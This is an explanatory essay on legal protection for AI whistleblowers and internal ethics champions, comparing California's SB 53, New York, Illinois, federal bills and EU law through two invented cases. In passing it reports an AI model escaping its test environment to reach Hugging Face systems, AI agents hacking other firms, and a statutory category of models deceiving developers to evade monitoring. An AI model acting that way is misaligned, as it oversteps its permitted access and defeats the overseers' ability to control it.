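# Whistleblower Protection and AI Ethics Champions Inside Organisations

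## What whistleblowers and ethics champions are meant to do

Whistleblower protection and ethics champions are two ways to get what employees know about an AI system to people who can act on it. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblower protection consists of the laws and company policies that forbid employers to punish whistleblowers for reporting. An ethics champion is an employee, usually with another full-time job, whom the organisation has chosen to raise AI ethics questions within a team and pass them to the right people. Champions support or report to the ethics team, which is made up of full-time specialists in responsible AI. Both arrangements are relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and to ordinary organisations that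 build or buy AI for purposes such as hiring or lending.

### Why insiders matter

Much of the evidence that a model is unsafe or unfair never leaves the company that made it. Developers keep private much of what they know about training data, safety problems found during development and internal test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as security and the protection of intellectual property. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they have released, which outsiders cannot test. The public can see even less of how companies decide to release a model, including whether any staff asked for more testing before the launch.

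Companies' own publications provide only part of this information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Developers tended to publish results from safety tests, but often with too little detail about the method for outsiders to reproduce them. Readers of a published score usually can't tell whether the test was completed.

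Some developers now let outside evaluators in, which helps, but how much the public learns depends on the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four options, from publishing nothing about the review to publishing a detailed report. If outsiders are told only that a review took place, they don't know what it found and cannot judge whether the developer fixed anything. Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks will be those who helped to create it. They are arguing for new legislation, and "only" may be too strong for a public model that outsiders can test, but it seems about right for anything that happened before release.

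Unfairness in an ordinary firm is hard to see from outside for a different reason. A rejected job applicant knows only their own result. Showing that a hiring model turns down older people at a higher rate requires the results and ages of all the applicants, and the firm holds that data. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy shields such software from the scrutiny that civil rights law depends on, and that whistleblowers offer one way around that secrecy.

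Insiders can be wrong, because most of them see only part of the system and may not know what another team has done about a problem.

In the first of two invented cases, an evaluator at a frontier developer tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Soon after a new model's release, the evaluator learns from the logs that somebody cut one of these tests short before the launch. Yet in its published safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and how it will respond, the company states that it completed the test. The evaluator does not know who stopped it or why, and so far nobody has come to harm. In the second case, an analyst at an ordinary firm checks the model that screens job applications and finds that it rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones with similar records.

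### The routes a concern can take

The evaluator could go to a colleague or champion, a manager, the internal channel, the board, a regulator or the press, roughly in that order. Later recipients tend to be more independent of whoever made the decision and to know less about the system.

A colleague can check the facts, such as whether the log is incomplete or another team finished the test on different machines. A champion can do the same and should also know who has the authority to decide. Microsoft, for example, expects every employee to contact a "Responsible AI Champ" when they need guidance. Neither the colleague nor the champion can order anyone to rerun a test. Organisational researchers call it "employee voice" when someone raises a concern or suggestion at work with a person who could act on it, and "silence" when they don't raise it. Most employee voice stays within everyday conversations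 like these, and most of it probably doesn't need to go further.

A manager can often fix the problem faster than anyone else. The evaluator's manager might rerun the test, ask for a correction to the published statement or press for limits on the model until the results are in. The analyst's manager might stop using the screening model that afternoon. But the manager may also have cut the test short, or be accountable for the launch date. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports that product managers have authority over product decisions, and that they resisted AI ethics workers' recommendations that threatened to delay a launch. The manager also decides the evaluator's assignments and appraisals. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to a worker because of a report. It ranges from dismissal to leaving someone out of meetings, and a line manager can easily carry out the milder forms.

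The internal channel is the organisation's own route for receiving and investigating concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a committee of the board. Its staff can pull records and interview people without asking the evaluator's manager, and they may accept anonymous reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Microsoft lets employees use its existing channels to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about its safety framework and how the company carries it out. But the company is investigating itself, and if the investigators answer to the executives who approved the release, the investigation won't be very independent.

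Unlike anyone lower down, a board of directors can overrule senior management. It could commission an outside review of the test or insist that the company correct its public statement. But directors depend on senior managers for most of what they know. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that directors need independent information because frontier developers now involve them in high-stakes decisions. A report from the evaluator might be the only account of the test that reaches them without passing through management. The board is a less natural place for the analyst to report, since it will rarely consider one screening model in one department.

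An external report is a report to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. A regulator may be able to demand the test logs, impose a fine or order a change, and the company cannot decline to take part. These powers depend on having a law to enforce, and a company can depart from its own safety policy without breaking any law, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The analyst is better placed, because age discrimination in hiring was unlawful in many countries long before firms used models to sort applicants. The agency also has to understand what it receives. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that any agency taking reports about AI should have technical experts or ready access to them, because an official who doesn't know what a complete test log looks like will learn little from a truncated one.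 A legislator has different tools, such as public hearings and, eventually, a new law.

A public disclosure is a report to the press or the public. A journalist cannot compel the company to hand over anything, but publication can inform everyone else at once, including customers, investors, legislators and other employees who had noticed something similar and thought they were alone. It also cannot be undone. The story may expose trade secrets or, worse, in the evaluator's case, details of a dangerous capability that might help somebody reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* raises this as a reason against protecting every disclosure about frontier models.

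*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for starting inside, which is that the company can correct its course early and avoid the financial and reputational damage of a public disclosure. It adds that the employee must have somewhere else to go if the company fails to respond. Starting inside seems right as a default, but in the 30 well-known cases examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), half of the people started outside, although people tended to move towards outside recipients over time. There can be good reasons to skip a step. If the evaluator's manager ordered the test stopped, telling the manager first mainly warns them, and if the model is already helping attackers, waiting a month for the compliance office allows another month of damage.

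The choice of recipient also affects the evaluator's legal position. The law forbids punishing someone for a protected disclosure, which is a report made by an eligible person, about a covered matter, to a permitted recipient. The evaluator may therefore be protected when reporting to a regulator but not when reporting the same facts to a newspaper, though the rules vary widely between jurisdictions. Under the common standard of reasonable belief, the law protects someone who had good grounds for the report, even if it proves mistaken. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. For example, if the evaluator reported an unfinished test after seeing only a log that broke off, and another team had in fact finished it, the evaluator would be wrong but could still meet the standard.

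### Persuasion and protection

A champion does the most good while people are still building the system and can easily change it. Ideally, the champion at the evaluator's company would have been present when somebody proposed shortening the test. The champion could have asked what the company would gain from the days saved, suggested moving the launch, or at least pointed out that the published statement would now be false. In the ordinary firm, a champion might have asked for a comparison of rejection rates by age before anyone switched the model on.

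These are all attempts to persuade. The champion works within the hierarchy and can go only as far as the people above allow. Even full-time ethics staff have little formal power. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes their mandate and their say in decisions as precarious, and notes that they use informal strategies to strengthen support. A part-time champion is unlikely to have more power. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, product teams also often consulted responsible AI staff only at the end of development, for example after training a model and before deploying it. By then, the main options left are to ship or delay.

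Whistleblower protection becomes important when ordinary persuasion has failed or would be unsafe to try. It restricts the employer's freedom to punish the evaluator, but gives the evaluator no say over the model. Even that restriction mostly takes effect after the punishment. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a worker who has suffered retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the job back. This can take months or years, and it does nothing about a model the company released in the meantime. Most of the safety benefit therefore has to come from what people expect. Employers hold back because retaliation could be expensive, and employees speak up because their employer is likely to hold back. Even a well-drafted statute may change very little if staff have never heard of it or don't believe it will protect them.

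An employer appoints ethics champions and can remove them, whereas legal protection for whistleblowers covers anyone who meets its conditions, including people management would not have chosen to raise ethical questions.

The line between ordinary work and whistleblowing is blurry, particularly for safety staff. Reporting a truncated test is part of an evaluator's job, but the same email to a manager could look like whistleblowing once the manager has told the evaluator to drop the issue. Ganz and Koch call concerns that people raise as part of their normal duties "duty speech", and they warn that employers may argue that such people were merely doing their jobs and deserve no protection as whistleblowers.

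Each arrangement could make the other work better. A manager who knows that the evaluator can safely go to a regulator has a reason to take even a polite question from the champion seriously. Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that well-designed protection encourages companies to correct problems internally. The champion, in turn, can check the facts early and settle a false alarm before it becomes an accusation. If the alarm is real, a written exchange with the champion would show that someone in the company had been told of the problem, and when, which could later help an investigator and help the evaluator show reasonable belief.

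They could also interfere with each other. A champion may answer to the same manager as the evaluator and may be unable to promise confidentiality. The evaluator may tell the champion, assume the matter is being handled, and wait, while nobody with authority over the model hears of it. A champion who passes the concern upwards takes on some of the evaluator's risk. If the company punishes champions for asking awkward questions, they will learn to avoid them, and employees will have one less reason to try raising concerns internally first.

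## Which reports about AI are protected in the United States

Many separate federal and state statutes, rather than a single rule, protect employees in the United States who report danger at work. Each statute decides whether a report is protected by testing who made it, what it was about and who received it. A report that fails any of these tests has no protection under that statute, even if it is true.

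### Illegality and danger

The subject-matter test causes the most trouble in AI. Most laws for private-sector workers protect reports that an employer has broken the law, and much of what worries AI employees is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give a recent example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government agency, it is unclear whether they would have had any protection, because the company might not yet have broken any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in an open letter in June 2024.

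Legislators have some reason to prefer illegality to danger as the test. A court can check whether a law forbids something, but judging danger requires a forecast, and competent people at the same company often disagree about it. If the test for danger were very loose, anyone who lost an argument about risk could take the dispute to a regulator and claim protection.

One compromise is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a standard federal law has used for government employees for decades. Courts consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they have not required it to be catastrophic. An engineer would probably meet this standard by reporting that a particular model had given working help with an attack and that the company planned to release it the following week without a fix. Telling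 an agency that advanced AI might one day be dangerous would probably not be enough.

The evaluator's unfinished test is a harder case because it shows only that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The report would be much stronger if the log also showed that the model was succeeding at the tasks when somebody stopped the test.

### The general laws

The Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal statute that contains this standard, covers only government employees. It could protect a federal official who tests AI models, but not an evaluator at a private company.

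Two other federal laws do cover the private sector: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. They mainly protect people who report securities fraud and related offences. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to members of Congress as well as to federal agencies, and Dodd-Frank sets no minimum sum of money for protection (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). An employee of an AI company might be able to use these laws if the company had misled its investors, for instance by telling them that a model had passed a safety test that nobody finished. The laws are much less useful when a company has put the public at risk without deceiving investors.

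State law is broader. California Labor Code 1102.5 applies to employees in every industry, which makes it more useful to the hiring analyst than any AI statute. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that somebody has violated a law, and can report to a public agency (including the police), a manager, or a colleague whose job allows them to investigate or correct the problem. So an analyst in California could report suspected age discrimination to a manager or a state agency. But section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or dangers that break no law.

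New York Labor Law 740 is broader on both points. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to a single person. An evaluator in New York could therefore report a dangerous model without identifying a law the company had broken. Unfortunately, most employees of the relevant companies live in California, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

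### What SB 53 added in California

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers of any size to report serious incidents to the state. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

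These sections apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. Developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, so it is hard to tell which companies meet the thresholds. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. By July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers governed by the state laws and the EU's AI Act. METR's list is probably the better guide now, at least for those four. It is less clear which smaller developers are covered, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still includes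 which companies the rules should cover among the choices facing California.

Within these companies, the new protection belongs to covered employees, whom the act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
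- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The evaluator, who tests for dangerous capabilities, almost certainly qualifies. Other jobs are harder to classify. The Institute for Law & AI notes that anyone working on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that outsiders obtain the weights, so on a broad reading the term could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. On a narrow reading, it might cover only the few people on the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but a court may have to decide, which would be too late for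 an employee who needs to know before sending an email.

A covered employee can report that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The second ground resembles the federal standard but is much narrower, because the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026), that is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or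 evading the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator's concern could easily fall outside this list. If the unfinished test measured how well the model helps a person carry out a cyberattack, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, no matter how many people it might hurt, because a human would be directing the attack. If the test measured help with a biological weapon, the danger could count.

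The act also limits who may receive the report. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the covered employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. Luskin points out that the act doesn't say whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. It also doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, but an employee can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5.

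Telling an ethics champion counts as reporting to a permitted recipient if the champion is another covered employee with authority to look into the problem. It may not count if the champion is a designer who volunteered for the role and can only pass messages on. The evaluator would be safer copying in a manager.

### Reports that a company broke SB 53

The most useful part of SB 53 for most employees may be outside its whistleblower sections, in the provisions that make safety promises legally binding. Breaking such a promise is now a violation of law, and section 1102.5 already protected any employee who reports a violation of law. The new whistleblower sections expressly preserve this right for people who are not covered employees.

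Before the act, a company could generally depart from its own safety policy without breaking any law. Now a large frontier developer violates the act if it fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI also lists as violations failing to publish a required transparency report and failing to report a critical safety incident on time, which normally means within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the institute, employees can now correct a company's statements about its safety framework with legal protection for the first time, though only by telling the government.

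This helps the evaluator a lot, because the doubtful statement about the test is in the company's published framework. Reasonable cause to believe that the statement was false and material should be enough, both for the evaluator and for an engineer in another department who had seen the same logs. The evaluator does not have to show that the model could kill 50 people or calculate anything. An employee with both kinds of concern would probably do well to report the broken promise first and the danger second.

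It also gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they report an incident to the state. Otherwise, an employee may reasonably believe that the company had not reported the incident, and report it again.

If protection relies on violations, an employee who reports that the company hid a critical safety incident will often be reporting late, because most such incidents require somebody to have been harmed already. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, where increased risk is enough. A company can also avoid violating its framework by promising very little in it, which leaves employees with fewer violations to report. Bullock describes xAI's framework as bare-bones and written in general terms, but judges that it complies with the act.

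### Is the scope too narrow?

Critics of SB 53 mostly object to the people and issues it leaves out. Some of these exclusions came from amendments near the end of the process that narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Contractors are not protected, although frontier companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Luskin notes that consultants and external auditors also lack protection. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee, but few people would want to be the first to try.

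The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries has drawn the most criticism. Taken literally, it means a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough for a protected report of danger. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that it will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI risk that precisely. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that might lead to hundreds of deaths in separate events over a year, say by giving many users bad instructions, could fall below the threshold every time.

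Luskin argues that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, where a good-faith concern would normally be enough. This seems somewhat overstated, because the act requires only reasonable cause to believe, which allows for honest mistakes. But the act is unusually demanding about what the employee must reasonably believe, which gives a company's lawyers plenty of grounds to dispute a claim.

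The best argument for a narrow scope is that it should produce better reports. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are best able to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding, and an attorney general's office with little AI expertise might struggle to handle many weaker warnings. Naming safety staff in the statute should also make it harder for an employer to dismiss their reports as "duty speech".

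That argument supports only part of what California did. It is a reason to limit who can report a danger, but it doesn't justify excluding a contractor who red-teams the model. It also doesn't support the 50-person threshold, since an evaluator who sees a risk of 30 deaths is as well informed as one who sees a risk of 60. New York has protected reports of danger to one person without limiting them to safety specialists.

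Even if the law protected more kinds of reports, the recipient might not be able to act on them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey came from a whistleblower support group, so its respondents may have been more worried than their colleagues, but their unanimity is still a bad sign. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) argues more broadly that lawmakers are empowering whistleblowers to raise safety concerns instead of regulating the technology.

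### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and resembles SB 53 in most respects. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes employee protections in an early version, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the enacted law has none. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's act, as Gluck (2026) describes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, but the amendments did not add California's whistleblower sections.

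This probably matters less than it would have in California, because Labor Law 740 already protects reports of danger in New York. The RAISE Act should strengthen that protection a little by creating new legal duties whose violation an employee can report. New York's employees mainly lose additional provisions, such as the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires of large developers, with monthly updates for the person who reported.

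Illinois followed California much more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which predates the signing, has the same definition of a covered employee as California's SB 53, the same threshold of more than 50 people and the same single-incident rule. Both laws require an anonymous internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the one in Illinois as an advance on California.

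The laws differ in who may receive a report. A covered employee in Illinois can go to the attorney general or to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives the companies' incident reports. SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for a good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new law. Because this provision names no recipient, METR suggests that it may protect a disclosure to the press or the public. If courts agree, it would go further than anything in SB 53. Relying on that reading before then would be risky, because the legislature may have left the recipients out by accident.

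Illinois may be narrower than California in one small respect. The engrossed Illinois text counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while California also counts loss of property. This weakens the argument that ordinary security staff are covered employees in Illinois.

### Proposals in Congress

The leading federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). It would cover any employer in commerce nationwide, including the analyst's firm.

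The US Senate's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a security lapse that might let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague whom the person reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem, but not to the press. Bullock calls the bill the gold standard for federal legislation on AI whistleblowers.

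The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports people who raise concerns about AI, warns that the bill could still miss evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as somebody who pays the individual for their work. Many evaluators work for an outside testing organisation. The developer pays that organisation rather than the evaluator, so the developer might not count as the evaluator's employer.

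The federal bill covers only violations of federal law, but a false statement about a safety framework, as in the invented case, violates SB 53, a California statute. To be protected under the bill, the evaluator would have to show a reasonable belief that the company had also broken a federal law or had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Because the danger provision requires a failure to respond, a company might argue that an employee who went to an agency on the first day had given it no chance to respond.

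In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Both the bill and the amendment were still proposals when they wrote in August. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

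A separate House proposal initially included whistleblower protection but later dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported dangers that broke no law. Bullock argues that this adds little, since state laws already protect reports of illegality, and says that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk was broader than the state laws' because it had no single-incident rule. That would not have helped whistleblowers much while the draft protected only reports of violations.

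The next version, the US House's *FRONTIER Act* of July 2026, had no whistleblower protections, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The post calls this odd because the bill created a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. The bill would not have stopped a company from firing an employee who used the channel.

That version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53. This could have weakened whistleblower protection in California even if the Labor Code sections had survived. If a developer no longer had a state-law duty to follow its framework, an employee who reported a breach of the framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law.

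*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of December 4, 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections would stay in place. The comparison doesn't mention whistleblower terms in any of them. Even without such terms, new federal duties would give employees more violations to report under state laws like section 1102.5.

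### The invented cases under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the evaluator and the analyst, assuming that each is an employee in the state concerned, that the evaluator's company is a large frontier developer, and that the report goes to a suitable government agency. The middle column covers a variant of the evaluator's case in which the company cut the test short but had never promised or claimed to complete it, so there is a possible danger but no obvious violation.

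| Law | Evaluator: false statement about the test | Evaluator: unfinished test, no false statement | Analyst: hiring model rejects older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, as a violation of SB 53 | No | Yes |
| California SB 53, section 1107.1 | Yes | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Probably, once the RAISE Act takes effect | If the danger is substantial and specific | Yes |
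| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Probably | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Only if it misled investors | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only with a federal violation or an unaddressed substantial and specific danger | Only with an unaddressed substantial and specific danger | Probably |

Although the evaluator in the middle column may be worried about something far more deadly, the analyst has firmer protection because age discrimination is illegal and releasing a half-tested model generally isn't. The evaluator's protection in California also depends heavily on being an employee. For an outside contractor doing the same work, both California rows would probably change to "no", even for the false statement.

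## How European and British law protects reports about AI

The European Union protects reports about AI mainly through a general whistleblowing law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum rules that every member state must write into its own law. It protects many more kinds of people than California's SB 53 does, and gives them more choice about where to report. But the report must concern a breach of law, so a danger that breaks no rule is as hard to report safely in most of Europe as in most of the United States. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive. Its own whistleblowing act is older and covers fewer people, but it does protect reports of danger.

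### The Directive's three tests

The Directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It would therefore protect a contractor who red-teams a model, whereas SB 53 would not. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and any company that the person reporting owns or works for. A developer could be retaliating illegally if it cancelled a testing organisation's contract because one of the organisation's evaluators had reported a problem.

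The Directive also protects a "facilitator", meaning someone who helps a person report in a work setting and whose help should stay confidential. An ethics champion who helped the evaluator write a report would probably count. In a guide to the Directive, Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers has no protection of its own.

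The subject-matter test is narrower. The report must concern EU law in one of the listed fields, which include financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. The definition of a breach is broad, and includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule even if it is technically lawful. A person can also report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to occur, or that somebody has tried to conceal one. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covered it.

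The Directive's list of fields does not include employment discrimination, even though age discrimination in hiring is illegal throughout the EU. To be protected, the analyst would have to report the screening model as a breach of data protection law, if it was one, or rely on a national law that goes further than the Directive's minimum.

Both the analyst and the evaluator could choose between the company's internal channel and a public authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but they can't make this a condition of protection.

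A public disclosure has stricter conditions. Normally the person must first report to an authority, not just internally, and give it three months, or six in justified cases, to take appropriate action. A person can go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing. The evaluator would have a good argument for skipping the authority if the model were already helping attackers, but a much weaker one if the model were half-tested and had not hurt anyone. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented this part differently, often with restrictions that make the press a last resort.

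### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not exist when the Directive's drafters chose which fields it would cover. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026.

Before that date, a report about AI was protected only if it also fell within one of the older fields. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a European Commission warning that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) at least partly disagrees, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law, which would have brought it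 under the Directive from the start. This could still matter to anyone who faced retaliation for reporting early.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act a few days before Article 87 took effect. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It changed neither Article 87 nor its starting date, but it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, so employees can't yet report a company for breaching them.

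The table shows which duties an employee can already report as breached. Its dates come from the Omnibus and, for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on especially harmful practices, such as systems that manipulate people | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
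| All general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for those already on the market by then |
| The most advanced general-purpose models: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
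| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

This helps the evaluator. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes cyber offence among those risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and loss of control. A test of how well a model helps a person carry out a cyberattack is therefore relevant, although SB 53 would not count that danger as a catastrophic risk. The evaluator also wouldn't need to point to a false public statement, because cutting the test short might itself breach the duty to evaluate. The company could answer that its other tests were adequate, and it might be right, but the evaluator would need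 only reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

The analyst, by contrast, will have to wait until December 2027 for the Act's rules on hiring systems.

The Act is weakest before a model is released. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An employee may be able to report that a breach is very likely to occur if the company plans to release the model, but the position is much less clear if the company intends to keep it for its own use. Koivula and Koch doubt whether risks from internal deployment alone would qualify.

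The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so the outcome could depend partly on how far the Act's exclusion for testing extends.

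### Uneven national laws

An employee who suffers retaliation usually depends on the national law that implements the Directive. Every member state had passed one by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. But in 2024 the European Commission found that several of these laws needed improvement, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation.

When the EU passed its Digital Markets Act and its regulation on crypto-assets, it amended the Directive to cover them. The official consolidated text of the Directive from December 2024, several months after the AI Act became law, lists no such amendment for the AI Act. A member state whose whistleblower statute names each EU law it covers may therefore have to add the AI Act to that statute. Until it does, an employee could argue that Article 87 of the AI Act applies directly, because EU regulations don't need national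 legislation to take effect. That seems like a good argument, but the employee might have to go to court to win it.

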